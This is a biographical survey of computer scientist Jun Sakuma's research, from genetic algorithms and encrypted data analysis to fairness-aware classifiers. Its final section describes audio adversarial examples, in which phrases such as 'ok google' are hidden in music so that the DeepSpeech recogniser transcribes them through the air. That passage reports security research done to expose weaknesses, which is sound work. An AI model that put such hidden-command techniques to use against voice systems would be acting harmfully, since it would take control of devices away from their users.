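# Jun Sakuma: career and main works, from Tokyo Tech and Tsukuba to RIKEN AIP and Science Tokyo

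## Tokyo Tech and IBM: evolutionary computation and the turn to privacy, to 2009

Jun Sakuma (佐久間淳) is a Japanese computer scientist who works on the privacy and security of machine learning. He is a professor at the Institute of Science Tokyo (Science Tokyo), formed in October 2024 when Tokyo Institute of Technology (Tokyo Tech) merged with Tokyo Medical and Dental University. He also directs the AI Security and Privacy Team at the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (RIKEN AIP), the AI centre that the research institute RIKEN opened in 2016. He began his research in evolutionary computation, a family of search methods inspired by natural selection, and from 2005 moved towards computing on data whose owners will not share them. He later worked on fairness, attacks on machine-learning models and the testing of large language models.

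A University of Tsukuba lecturer profile lists his posts, with dates, up to 2016. The Institute of Science Tokyo dates his current professorship from April 2023, when the university was still Tokyo Tech.

| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Doctorate in engineering | Tokyo Tech |
| 2003–2004 | Researcher | IBM Tokyo Research Laboratory |
| 2004–2009 | Assistant professor | Tokyo Tech |
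| 2009–2016 | Associate professor | University of Tsukuba |
| 2016–2023 | Professor | University of Tsukuba |
| From 2016 | Team leader, AI Security and Privacy | RIKEN AIP |
| From April 2023 | Professor, School of Computing | Tokyo Tech, now Science Tokyo |

Sakuma spent the period up to 2009 at Tokyo Tech, apart from the year at IBM. His constant co-author there was Shigenobu Kobayashi, a professor in its Interdisciplinary Graduate School of Science and Engineering. Kobayashi's group worked on genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning, and Sakuma's early papers draw on both.

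### Searching with a population

A real-coded genetic algorithm is a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions, written as lists of real numbers, and combines the better ones to make new candidates. Kobayashi's group used such algorithms for lens design, where each list gives the curvatures and spacings of the glass. The program starts with, say, a hundred random lists. It picks a few as parents and mixes their numbers to produce children, a step called crossover. Then it computes how well each child would perform and keeps the good candidates, a step called selection. It repeats these steps on the new population until the candidates stop improving. The program uses only the value of the function it is optimising at each point it tries, so it doesn't need a formula for the function's slope.

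How well a genetic algorithm searches depends almost entirely on its crossover. Mimura (三村), in *実数値GAに効率的な交叉法* (roughly, "An efficient crossover for real-coded GAs"), gives the rule of thumb that parents far apart should have children far apart, and similar parents should have similar children. The search then ranges widely while the population is scattered and narrows as the population converges. Genetic algorithms that store numbers as strings of bits break this rule easily. In binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so these neighbouring numbers differ in every bit, and mixing their bits can produce a number far from both.

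Sakuma started from the unimodal normal distribution crossover (UNDX), which Isao Ono, another regular co-author, had developed with colleagues. It generates children in a bell-shaped distribution around the middle of their parents. Kita, Ono and Kobayashi (2002), in *Theoretical Analysis of the Unimodal Normal Distribution Crossover for Real-coded Genetic Algorithms*, noted that UNDX did well on functions with many peaks and strongly interacting variables, but that researchers had judged crossovers only on benchmark problems.

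In 2002, before Sakuma's doctorate, he and Kobayashi pointed out in *Extrapolation-Directed Crossover Considering Sampling Bias in Real-coded Genetic Algorithm* that UNDX-m, a version of UNDX with more parents, is biased towards the inside of the region the population already covers. If the best solution sits in a corner of the search space, or at the far end of a long narrow ridge, the population tends to converge before reaching it. They therefore combined UNDX-m with a second crossover, EDX, which deliberately produces children further out. In their experiments, the new algorithm could handle ridge functions with more than a hundred dimensions and a many-peaked function whose optimum lay in a corner. These were test functions of known shape, so the results are better evidence for the diagnosis than for success on a real design problem.

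The group also worked for years on a related problem. Some landscapes have several large valleys, and the population converges on one that looks promising while the true optimum lies in another. Kinoshita, Sakuma and colleagues (2008), in *A New Framework of Real-Coded GA for UV-Structure Functions*, observed that this "UV-structure" is common in real problems and that most existing real-coded algorithms perform poorly on it.

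Sakuma's more theoretical contribution was to ask what a crossover is doing in statistical terms. Sakuma and Kobayashi (2007), in *Real-coded Crossovers as a Role of Kernel Density Estimator*, split the operation in two: it estimates a probability distribution from the parents and then draws new points from that estimate. The algorithm never writes the distribution down, but it is there implicitly. Kernel density estimation is the standard way to do the same thing openly. Given data points x₁ to xₙ, it places a small bump K on each and averages them:

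p(x) = (1/n) Σ K(x − xᵢ)

The averaged curve is high where the data are dense and low where they are sparse. If an algorithm repeatedly picks parents at random and draws a child from a bell-shaped distribution around them, the children also follow an average of bumps, one for each choice of parents. With UNDX, the spread of the parents sets the width of each bump.

The crossover can also be used on data, outside the genetic algorithm. Sakuma and Kobayashi applied it to Gaussian mixtures, models that describe data as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and to expectation-maximization, the usual procedure for fitting them. The group had been exploring the idea for some years. Kobayashi and Kimura (2003), in their *2003 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, described a fitting method with UNDX-m as the kernel and reported that it estimated high-dimensional models well on a character-recognition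 task. This work extended an optimisation tool to data analysis, the field of most of Sakuma's later research.

Sakuma also worked on optimisation itself in these years. At GECCO 2006, the main conference on evolutionary computation, Ken Harada, Sakuma, Kobayashi and others presented the Pareto descent method, which handles several objectives at once, such as cost and weight. Near any candidate solution there are usually directions in which every objective improves. A Pareto descent direction is one of these that no other direction beats on all objectives together. The method finds such directions by linear programming, which takes little computation, and moves the candidate along them. Because it searches locally, it stops at the nearest compromise between the objectives. A companion paper from the same year addresses this limitation, and its subtitle, "GA then LS", recommends running the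 genetic algorithm first and local search afterwards. The National Institute of Informatics lists the paper in its database of KAKENHI, Japan's main public research grants.

The other line of work began with Youhei Akimoto, who was still Sakuma's co-author in the 2020s. At GECCO 2008, Akimoto, Sakuma, Ono and Kobayashi presented a modification of CMA-ES, a leading method for optimising functions of real numbers. CMA-ES draws candidates from a normal distribution with centre m and covariance σ²C. The matrix C describes the distribution's shape and the step size σ its overall scale, and the method adapts both as it runs. Their effects overlap, since multiplying C by four and halving σ leaves the distribution unchanged, so adapting one can undo or exaggerate the effect of adapting the other. The "functionally specialized" CMA-ES prevents this overlap by using C only for shape and σ only for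 scale.

### Computing on data that nobody will share

Sakuma turned to privacy in 2005, soon after returning from IBM. At that year's Computer Security Symposium in Japan, Sakuma and Naohiko Uramoto presented a secure multi-party method for SNP linkage analysis. SNPs are places where people's genomes differ by a single letter, and linkage analysis looks for genetic markers that families pass on together with a disease. Such studies need data from many people, and the institutions that hold the data may not be free to pool them. NII lists the paper under a 2005–2006 grant for privacy-aware optimisation among several parties, with Kobayashi as principal investigator. The project thus included both genome privacy, which Sakuma took up again at Tsukuba, and optimisation, the group's existing subject.

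Secure multi-party computation methods let several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. One of the main tools is homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers, so that only the result needs to be decrypted. Sakuma's work in this period used the additive kind, which allows encrypted numbers to be added.

Suppose that two hospitals want to know how many patients they have between them with a rare condition. One has 12 and the other has 7. Each encrypts its count with the same public key, which anyone may know. In a system such as Paillier's, multiplying the two encrypted numbers yields an encryption of their sum:

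e(12) · e(7) = e(19)

The hospitals then decrypt the product and read 19, without either decrypting the other's count. Neither hospital may hold the whole decryption key, or it could open the other's message. A threshold system therefore gives each hospital a share of the key, so that decryption takes both. The encryption also uses fresh random numbers each time, so two encryptions of 7 look unrelated and nobody can find the count by encrypting guesses.

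In this example, the hospital with 12 patients can subtract 12 from the total of 19 and learn that the other hospital has 7. With only two parties, even good encryption can't prevent this. Secure computation guarantees only that nobody learns more than the result and their own input imply, which can still reveal a lot about the other inputs.

Additive encryption can add two hidden numbers and multiply a hidden number by a known whole number, since that is repeated addition, but it cannot by itself compare two hidden numbers or divide them. Secure function evaluation, a technique going back to Andrew Yao in the 1980s, can handle these steps. It can compute any function privately but becomes very slow when the inputs are large. In much of his work in these years, Sakuma arranged calculations so that most steps were fast additions and only the rest needed secure function evaluation.

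The 2006 papers show how this grew out of optimisation. Several deal with the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A tour can be written as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each road, and the road lengths as a second list. The length of the tour is then the scalar product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If one party holds the tours and another the lengths, a search procedure does not have to reveal any length, because selection only requires finding out which of two tours is shorter. Sakuma and Kobayashi therefore proposed a protocol for comparing scalar products privately and used it to build a secure search for distributed travelling-salesman problems.

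They took a similar approach to clustering. The k-means method sorts data into k groups by assigning each point to the nearest of k centres, moving each centre to the average of its points, and repeating. At a cryptography symposium in 2006, Sakuma and Kobayashi presented a private averaging protocol for peer-to-peer networks and a private version of k-means. The clustering work appeared at PAKDD, an international data-mining conference, in 2008, and a journal version followed in 2009.

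### Privacy-preserving reinforcement learning

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Sakuma, Kobayashi and Wright, 2008), the best-developed work of the period, combines the group's two subjects, learning and optimisation, with cryptography. It appeared at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Rebecca Wright was a computer scientist at Rutgers University who had already worked on private clustering. Sakuma did part of the research as a visitor at the DIMACS Center.

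Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A program, the agent, observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward, and gradually works out a policy, a rule for what to do in each state. The version in the paper keeps a table of Q-values, where Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. After each step the learning rule SARSA corrects one entry of the table:

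Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, α is the learning rate, and γ is the discount factor for future rewards.

The paper distinguishes two ways in which experience can be divided between owners. Data is partitioned by time when only one agent interacts with the environment at any step, as with two companies that have each kept a history of mailing catalogues to customers. It is partitioned by observation when the agents act at the same moment but each sees only its own part of the state. The example is two competing factories that could pass jobs to each other when busy but do not want to disclose their backlogs. An earlier private method, by Zhang and Makedon in 2005, covered only data partitioned by time and did not guarantee the best policy.

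Sakuma and colleagues wanted all agents to end with the same policy they would have learned from pooled data, without any agent learning anything it could not infer from that policy and its own records. This rules out revealing even the Q-values along the way. The guarantee assumes "semi-honest" agents, which follow the protocol but may study every message they receive.

When the data are split by time, A learns first and B continues. A encrypts its table of Q-values with its own public key and sends it to B. B acts, receives a reward and must update one entry that it cannot read. The update consists almost entirely of addition and multiplication by known constants, which B can do on the encrypted values. The encryption works only on whole numbers, but α and γ are fractions, so B multiplies everything by a large integer K. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, for instance, K = 100 turns the multipliers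 α and αγ into 10 and 9. A second integer, L, scales up the rewards so that later rounding has little effect.

B now holds an encryption of K times the correction and must divide it by K, but the encryption does not allow division. B therefore subtracts a random number from the encrypted value and sends the result to A, who decrypts it and sees only noise. A's value and B's random number add up to the true value. The two agents enter them into a small secure function evaluation, which does the division and gives each agent a random-looking share of the quotient. A encrypts its share and sends it to B, who adds its own share to get the encrypted correction. When the other agent's turn comes, another secure step moves the table from one agent's key to the other's.

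Data split by observation require a more complex protocol, because neither agent knows which entry of the table to correct. Each agent holds a share of one decryption key. A knows its own half of the state and action, so it sends B the encrypted entries for every possible value of B's half. B selects the right ones and computes the encrypted correction, with A's help in the division. B then returns a full table with the correction in one cell and an encrypted zero in every other, and A adds this table to its own. A cannot distinguish fresh encryptions of zero from encryptions of other values, so it cannot tell which entry has changed.

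So far the agents have chosen their actions at random. In practice, a learning agent usually takes the action that currently looks best, with occasional experiments, and finding that action requires comparing hidden values. In the factory case, B shuffles the order of its own actions and masks the values before a private comparison, so that A learns its own best action but only a meaningless index for B's. Each agent now sees its own best actions during learning, which the original goal forbade, so the paper gives a weaker guarantee for this case.

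They tested the protocol on two small problems, with 1024-bit keys and a 1.2 GHz computer. In the random walk, an agent moves left or right along 40 positions and earns a reward only when it reaches the end. A learns for 15,000 steps, then B for 15,000. In the load-balancing task, each factory has a backlog of 0 to 5 jobs and decides at every step whether to pass one on. Long backlogs lower its reward, and passing a job on lowers it slightly. The random-walk figures below are for random action selection.

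| Method | Random walk: time | Runs reaching the goal | Load balancing: time | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data, no privacy | 0.9 s | 30 of 30 | 5.1 s | 90.0 |
| Agents share rewards only | not tested | not tested | 5.2 s | 87.4 |
| Agents learn separately | 0.5 s | 8 of 30 | 5.8 s | 84.2 |
| The private protocol | 4,710 s | 30 of 30 | 885,000 s | 90.0 |
| Secure function evaluation throughout | over 7 million s | 30 of 30 | over 20 million s | 90.0 |

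The protocol matches the accuracy of pooled learning in both tasks. Load balancing gives a fairer comparison with separate learning than the random walk, where a separate agent had only half as many steps to learn from. In load balancing, factories that learned alone acted selfishly, and cooperation raised the reward by about 7%.

The private protocol was far slower than learning from pooled data. In the random walk, pooled learning finished in under a second, while the protocol took about 80 minutes, or more than nine hours when the agents chose the actions that looked best. Load balancing took ten days instead of five seconds, a slowdown of roughly 170,000 times. Sakuma and his coauthors rate the protocol's computation as "medium", which is fair only in comparison with using secure function evaluation for the whole task. The protocol was at least 1,400 times faster than that in the random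 walk, but only about 20 times faster in load balancing. The load-balancing problem was also tiny, since two factories with six backlog levels and two choices each make a table of 144 entries. The protocol has to send encrypted entries for every possible state and action of the other agent, so it quickly becomes much slower on larger problems.

Faster computers would reduce the computing time, but the method has other limits. The proofs do not cover a dishonest agent that departs from the protocol. The paper describes the method only for two agents and leaves larger groups to an extended version. In the factory task, actions cannot stay secret, because a factory can tell when a job arrives from its rival. The finished policy may also reveal something about the data behind it, as in the subtraction problem of the two hospitals, though less directly. The guarantee explicitly allows this.

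Differential privacy takes a different approach to this last problem. It guarantees, usually by adding random noise, that changing one person's data only slightly changes the probability of any published result. Balle, Gomrokchi and Precup's *Differentially Private Policy Evaluation* (2016) presented the first differentially private algorithms for reinforcement learning, eight years after the ICML paper, but these only assessed a fixed policy. The broader question is still open, and the position paper *Rethinking Privacy in RL for Sequential Decision-making in the Age of LLMs* (2025) called for new theoretical frameworks and practical mechanisms.

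Sakuma applied the cryptographic approach to other tasks. His own grant for 2008–2009 supported work on private optimisation and learning among several agents. In July 2009, at the SIGIR information-retrieval conference in Boston, he and Kobayashi presented a way to analyse the links of private weighted graphs. In Nanjing that November, he and Wright presented a private method for estimating how well a model will do on new data, which lets the owners of separate data sets choose a model together.

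## Tsukuba: private data analysis and fairness, 2009 to 2018

At Tokyo Tech, Sakuma's protocols required the data's owners to do all the computing themselves, which could take days. At the University of Tsukuba, he moved most of that work to a rented server. NII lists his Young Scientists (A) grant for 2012–2016 as a project on "outsourcing" privacy-preserving data mining. The owners upload encrypted data, and a cloud server does the calculation without being able to read the data.

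His next large grant, for 2016–2018, provided 12.3 million yen in direct costs and had a wider scope. In its final report, *Statistical Security of Machine Learning* (2020), Sakuma argued that if machine learning is to take over decisions from human experts, in areas such as diagnosis or public policy, it needs theoretical guarantees that it won't leak personal information, discriminate, or let anyone manipulate it in their own favour. He worked mainly on leaks and discrimination at Tsukuba, and manipulation became one of his team's subjects at RIKEN AIP.

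### Medical data on a server that cannot read them

The medical work began with Hiroaki Kikuchi of Meiji University, who led a 2010–2013 project on privacy-preserving epidemiology for "vertically partitioned" data, where different institutions hold different facts about the same people. For example, one might have a list of people exposed to radiation, and another a list of people who later fell ill. An epidemiologist needs to know how many people are on both lists, but neither institution is allowed to share its list. Kikuchi and Sakuma worked on estimating this number without revealing the lists, and in 2013 they presented a protocol for studying the health effects of radiation.

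Genetics has the same problem on a much larger scale. A genome-wide association study compares people who have a disease with people who don't, at hundreds of thousands of SNPs, to find variants that are more common among the sick. In *Privacy-preserving genome-wide association studies on cloud environment using fully homomorphic encryption* (2015), Wen-jie Lu of Tsukuba, Yoshiji Yamada of Mie University and Sakuma showed how to run such a study on encrypted data. Hospitals, research institutes or the subjects themselves encrypt the data with a key that the researcher has issued, and the cloud server merges the encrypted data and computes on it. Only the researcher can decrypt the result.

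The server mostly counts. Suppose four people have the genotypes AA, Aa, aa and AA, and the first and last are ill. The number of A's each person carries gives the list (2, 1, 0, 2), and marking illness with a 1 gives the list (1, 0, 0, 1). The scalar product of the two lists is 4, so the sick people carry four copies of A between them. The server also needs the total number of A's, which is 5, and the number of sick people, which is 2. The rest of the table follows by subtraction. The sick carry no copies of a, and the healthy carry one A and three a's. Each SNP therefore takes three scalar products, the same operation that Sakuma had used for private travelling-salesman problems in 2006.

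What made this fast was a way of packing a whole list into one encrypted message. Fully homomorphic encryption allows both addition and multiplication of encrypted numbers, and the scheme that Lu and colleagues used encrypts polynomials. They wrote one list forwards and the other backwards with a minus sign:

u₀ + u₁x + u₂x² + …  and  −(v₀xⁿ + v₁xⁿ⁻¹ + v₂xⁿ⁻² + …)

In this scheme's arithmetic, xⁿ equals −1. When the server multiplies the two polynomials, each matching pair gives −uᵢvᵢxⁿ, which equals uᵢvᵢ. All other pairs keep some power of x, so the constant term of the product is the scalar product. With n = 8,192, one encrypted multiplication replaces up to 8,192 separate ones.

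Lu and colleagues estimated that an earlier method by Lauter and others would need about 2,000 days for a million SNPs, compared with 12 hours for theirs. They did not run the older method in full, but timed its basic operations in their own software and extrapolated. Their 10,000 subjects were also artificial, which is reasonable in a test of speed.

Two years later, *Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Analysis of Categorical, Ordinal and Numerical Data* (Lu, Kawasaki and Sakuma, 2017) extended the approach to common statistics such as percentiles, cross-tabulations and linear regression. Computing these requires comparisons and divisions, which had slowed down the 2008 reinforcement-learning protocol.

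To test whether a hidden number a is larger than b, the server computes a − b − w for every possible gap w = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a is larger than b, one of the results is zero. For example, if a = 5 and b = 3, the result is zero at w = 2. Otherwise, none of the results is zero. The server multiplies each result by a random number and shuffles them, so whoever decrypts them learns only whether one of them is zero. The method needs one entry for every possible gap, so the number of entries doubles with each extra binary digit. Lu and colleagues considered 12 to 16 digits enough for quantities like age, and admitted that the method is inefficient for large numbers.

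For regression, the server inverts a matrix by repeated multiplication and subtraction, which avoids almost all division. This leaves the answer too large by a known factor, so the analyst divides by that factor after decryption.

| Task | Data | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Testing SNPs for association with a disease (2015) | 10,000 artificial subjects, 1 million SNPs | about 12 hours |
| Testing which SNPs tend to occur together (2015) | 10,000 artificial subjects, about 500,000 pairs | about 11 hours |
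| Cross-tabulation, 8 by 6 categories, small counts hidden (2017) | 4,000 census records | about 5 minutes |
| Percentile of age (2017) | about 32,000 census records | about 6 minutes |
| Linear regression on 6 variables (2017) | over 40,000 records | under 15 minutes |

These times are long by ordinary standards but practical, unlike the ten days for two toy factories. In a talk titled *遺伝情報と医療情報のアウトソーシング型プライバシ保護統計解析* (roughly, "Outsourced privacy-preserving statistical analysis of genetic and medical data"), Sakuma said the regression ran 20 times as fast as the previous encrypted method. *HEaaN-STAT* (2024), a toolkit for encrypted statistics, covers the same kinds of data, and its developers have used it in business applications.

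In the same talk, Sakuma described the larger aim as turning isolated small data sets into big data. Because a genome is expensive to analyse but stays the same for life, he proposed storing it once, encrypted, in the cloud, where research institutes could search for disease genes and hospitals could predict a patient's risks or choose drugs. Encryption alone doesn't control who may run which analysis, so he, Lu, Takashi Nishide and Noboru Kunihiro added a second layer that enforces the patient's conditions, such as "only for research purposes". According to Sakuma's grant report, this adds an overhead of 10% or less. The medical partnership also produced ordinary genetics research. The University of Tsukuba lists papers from 2019 in which Yamada, Sakuma and others identified genes linked to early stroke and diabetes.

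These systems are secure only if the server and the researcher do not work together. The server has the encrypted records and the researcher has the key, so together they could read everything. The proofs also assume that the server follows the protocol, which Lu and colleagues thought reasonable for a company with a reputation to protect.

The output of the 2015 method is also a weakness. *Towards practical privacy-preserving genome-wide association study* points out that it gives the researcher enough information to rebuild the whole frequency table for each SNP. In 2008 Homer and others had shown that with frequencies for a great many SNPs, someone who already has a person's genome can work out whether that person was in the group with the disease. The US National Institutes of Health stopped publishing such statistics as a result. The paper's own system reveals only whether each association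 is significant. This leaks less information, but the published results still depend on the people in the data.

### Differential privacy and the chi-squared test

Differential privacy limits what the output itself can reveal. Let M be a randomised procedure, and let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

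Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The smaller ε is, the closer the two probabilities must be.

For example, in an old survey technique, people asked whether they have ever tried marijuana first flip a coin in secret. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and say yes or no depending on the second flip. Someone who has tried marijuana says yes with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can be sure what a single yes means, but the survey can still estimate how many people have tried marijuana. If the true share is p, the expected share of yeses is 1/4 + p/2, so 40% yeses gives an estimate of 30%. This estimate becomes very unreliable with few respondents. Takao Murakami, Hideitsu Hino and Sakuma worked on that problem in 2018, and Sakuma reported that their correction clearly outperformed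 the standard reconstruction on small samples of location and census data.

Statistical tests are harder to protect. The chi-squared test checks whether two things, such as smoking and lung cancer, are related. It compares the four counts in a table (smokers with cancer, smokers without, and so on) with the counts expected if smoking made no difference. The further apart they are, the larger the test statistic. For a table of this size, researchers usually report a link if the statistic exceeds 3.84, because chance alone produces a value that high only 5% of the time.

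If random noise is added to the statistic, this 5% no longer holds. The noise will sometimes push a value of 2 above the threshold when there is no real link, so the test raises too many false alarms. Raising the threshold compensates for this, but the test then misses more real links. Wang, Lee and Kifer (2015) described similar problems in the field, where adding noise to the result risked drowning out the data and adding it to the counts beforehand gave very unreliable p-values.

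Most researchers had concentrated on false alarms, but Kakizaki, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2017) also analysed missed links in *Differentially Private Chi-squared Test by Unit Circle Mechanism*. They found that when noise is added to the statistic, the main term in the bound on the missed-link error is O(1), so it does not shrink as the number of people in the study grows. Kazuya Kakizaki and Kazuto Fukuchi were both at Tsukuba and continued to work with Sakuma into the 2020s.

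Their alternative, the unit circle mechanism, treats the table as a point on a plane, with two of its counts as coordinates. The tables that show no significant link fill an ellipse. The mechanism rescales the plane so that this ellipse becomes a circle of radius 1. It then adds noise to the point's distance from the centre and reports a link if the noisy distance is greater than 1.

The advantage comes as the study grows, because the ellipse gets bigger while changing one person's record still moves the point by the same small step in the original plane. The ellipse's narrow side grows roughly in proportion to √N for N people. One person's step is therefore smaller after rescaling, and less noise is enough to hide it. The error term falls from O(1) to O(exp(−√N)).

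Kakizaki and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 randomly generated tables. With thresholds adjusted for the noise, all the methods kept the false alarm rate at 5%. As the sample grew, the unit circle mechanism gained power faster than adding noise to the statistic, but it did about as well as adding noise to the counts. Its advantage over adding noise to the counts is therefore theoretical, because nobody had derived a bound on how often that method misses real links.

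A genome study runs the test up to a million times, which at a 5% error rate would produce 50,000 false alarms. The paper therefore also gives procedures that limit the chance of even one false alarm across all the tests, which earlier private methods had not done. Sakuma's concern about false findings extended beyond privacy. In his talk on medical data, he said that epidemiologists design a study carefully and then ask whether the result is significant, while big-data analysts explore whatever data they have and make a good find "if we are lucky". He ended by asking how to get significant findings from that kind of exploration.

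### Anonymization as a contest

Many organisations don't use differential privacy but instead remove names, blur ages and addresses, and hope that nobody can be identified. In "Ice and Fire", a 2016 conference paper, Kikuchi, Sakuma and others proposed a competition to test such methods. Contestants would anonymize a shared set of artificial personal records, and others would try to re-identify the people in it. The paper sets out metrics for both security and usefulness, because deleting all the data would prevent re-identification but leave nothing to use. It also provides sample algorithms and the design of a platform for judging entries.

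A contest can only show that a method survived the attacks the contestants thought of, whereas the guarantee of differential privacy holds against any attack. But a contest can test the methods that companies already use. Kikuchi later led a KAKENHI project on anonymization contests from 2018 to 2022, with Sakuma as a member.

Also in 2016, Kodansha published Sakuma's 240-page textbook *データ解析におけるプライバシ保護* ("Privacy Protection in Data Analysis").

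### The prejudice remover

Sakuma's work on fairness began alongside his privacy research and used some of the same mathematics. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (2012) made the connection explicit by describing a fair decision as one that reveals nothing about a sensitive attribute such as gender or race. Sakuma was the fourth author, after Toshihiro Kamishima, Shotaro Akaho and Hideki Asoh of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. They presented the paper at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference.

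Deleting the sensitive attribute doesn't work well as a remedy. If people of one race mostly live in one district, a model that uses addresses can discriminate by race even when race isn't in the data. The paper cites an earlier experiment on US census records, in which about 30% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, a gap of 19 percentage points. A simple classifier trained on these records widened the gap to 34 points in its predictions. When the gender column was removed, the gap was still 28 points.

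Kamishima and colleagues therefore measured the dependence directly. Their prejudice index is the mutual information between the decision y and the sensitive attribute s:

PI = Σ P(y, s) ln [ P(y, s) / (P(y) P(s)) ]

Suppose that a bank has two equally large groups of applicants and approves 60% of one and 30% of the other, so 45% overall. Since P(y, s)/P(s) is the rate within a group, the index is

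½ [0.6 ln(0.6/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.55) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.55)] ≈ 0.046

The index is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. If the bank approves both groups at the same rate, every fraction is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the index is 0. For two groups of equal size, the index reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when the bank approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

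The prejudice remover multiplies this index by a weight η and adds the result to the quantity that a classifier minimises in training. At η = 0, the classifier is trained only for accuracy. Increasing η makes its decisions less dependent on the sensitive attribute but also less accurate. Kamishima and colleagues added the prejudice remover to logistic regression and tested it on 16,281 of the census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

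| Method | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85.1% | 0.189 |
| The same without gender | 85.0% | 0.184 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 5 | 84.2% | 0.143 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 15 | 80.1% | 0.050 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 30 | 76.9% | 0.010 |
| Calders and Verwer's method | 81.3% | −0.002 |

With a modest penalty of η = 5, the gap shrinks by about a quarter and accuracy falls by less than one point. The result at η = 30 is much less impressive than it looks, because the classifier is barely more accurate than a program that answers "low" every time. Such a program would be right about 76% of the time, since only about 24% of the people in these records had high incomes. The older method of Calders and Verwer, which adjusts a simple probabilistic model until the gap disappears, removed it almost entirely and kept more accuracy. Kamishima and colleagues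 acknowledged that their own method was less efficient.

They defended the prejudice remover on other grounds, arguing that equal approval rates can ignore real differences between people, such as their ability to repay a loan. Calders and Verwer's method, they argued, raises the score of everyone in the disadvantaged group equally, while the prejudice remover can favour those able to repay by relying less on features tied to the sensitive attribute and more on the others. Their evidence for this is weak. In a test on artificial data, the weight on the tied feature had a magnitude of 53.0, against 55.3 for the independent one, so the classifier still relied on both almost equally.

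Even if the argument is right, it concerns only who gets approved within a group, and the harder objection is about differences between groups. Kamishima and colleagues cite work by Žliobaitė and others, who would accept a lower admission rate for women at a university if women more often applied to the most competitive programmes. The prejudice index counts the whole difference as prejudice. Whether that is right depends on why the groups differ, which the data may not reveal. If a bank has unfairly refused people for years, its records are unfair, and a classifier's "accuracy" on them partly measures how well it copies the bank's past decisions. Kamishima and colleagues call this problem "negative legacy" and say it is hard to detect or correct without additional information.

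The penalty was practical because it could be added to any classifier that outputs probabilities and is trained in this way. The open-source fairness toolkit AIF360 includes it. Fukuchi and Sakuma developed the theory further from 2013, and in 2018 Kamishima's group, working with Sakuma, applied the idea to recommendations. Earlier methods had equalised only the average predicted rating across groups, while the 2018 methods also equalised the spread.

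In his *AI Security and Privacy Team* poster for fiscal year 2022, Sakuma reported that a paper on fairness in machine learning won the Test of Time Award at ECML PKDD 2022. The poster gives no title, but it is almost certainly the prejudice remover paper, which appeared at the same conference ten years earlier.

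## RIKEN AIP: protecting machine learning from attack, 2016 to 2023

In 2016, the year he became a full professor at Tsukuba, Sakuma took charge of the new AI Security and Privacy Team at RIKEN AIP. The centre had opened that April with money from Japan's education ministry. According to RIKEN AIP's *About AIP*, it began full operation the next fiscal year, when it opened an office in Nihonbashi, Tokyo. Sakuma's team belonged to the centre's research group on AI in society. The team's postal address is on the University of Tsukuba's campus.

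Also in April 2016, he joined the expert committee for an ISO working group that writes standards on identity management and privacy technology. The Institute of Science Tokyo still listed him as a member in March 2026.

In his research summary for RIKEN, Sakuma says the team aims to stop AI from leaking private data and to stop attackers from manipulating it or making it harm people against its designers' intent. Both aims also appeared in his 2016–2018 grant.

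In *AI Security & Privacy Team*, a poster for a RIKEN symposium, Sakuma (2020) treated fairness as part of protecting machine learning, since malicious people can attack that too. The team showed that a company publishing a sample of its model's decisions to prove the model is fair could choose a sample that makes an unfair model look fair but still closely resembles the full data. In a test on census records, the faked sample looked much fairer than the original data, and a standard measure of distance between data sets did not detect the manipulation.

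### Commands hidden in music

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a machine-learning model misreads it. In the best-known case, a model recognises a photograph of a panda, but after someone adds faint noise it reports a gibbon. A person still sees a panda. Formally, the attacker starts from an input x and looks for an altered version x̃ such that

f(x̃) = l  and  ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ δ

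Here f is the model, l is the answer the attacker wants, and δ limits the size of the change so that people don't notice it.

By 2018 researchers could do this to speech recognition, but mostly with sound files fed straight into the model. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, a neural-network speech recogniser, worked every time with files but always failed through a loudspeaker, because echoes and noise from the speaker and microphone destroyed the fine alterations. Another group had succeeded through the air, but only against an older type of recogniser.

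Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, were the first to make such an attack on DeepSpeech work through the air. Hiromu Yakura was also at Tsukuba and RIKEN AIP, and the two presented the paper at IJCAI, a major AI conference, in 2019. Their general idea was to allow for the effects of playback and recording while computing the alteration, so that it would survive them. (NII's grant database credits the paper to Thien Tran, whose own 2019 paper with Sakuma was about predicting epidemics from search-engine logs.)

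They hid each of three phrases in two four-second clips of music, one from a Bach cello suite and one from a song by Owl City. They played each result ten times through a speaker about half a metre from a microphone, and ten times over FM radio to a receiver in the same room. For all six combinations, they found a version that DeepSpeech transcribed as the target phrase every time. They also asked 25 people online to listen to each one.

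| Music | Hidden phrase | Music relative to added sound | Listeners who noticed something odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | "hello world" | 9.3 dB | 36% |
| Bach | "open the door" | 5.3 dB | 56% |
| Bach | "ok google" | 0.2 dB | 48% |
| Owl City | "hello world" | 11.8 dB | 32% |
| Owl City | "open the door" | 13.4 dB | 44% |
| Owl City | "ok google" | 2.6 dB | 48% |

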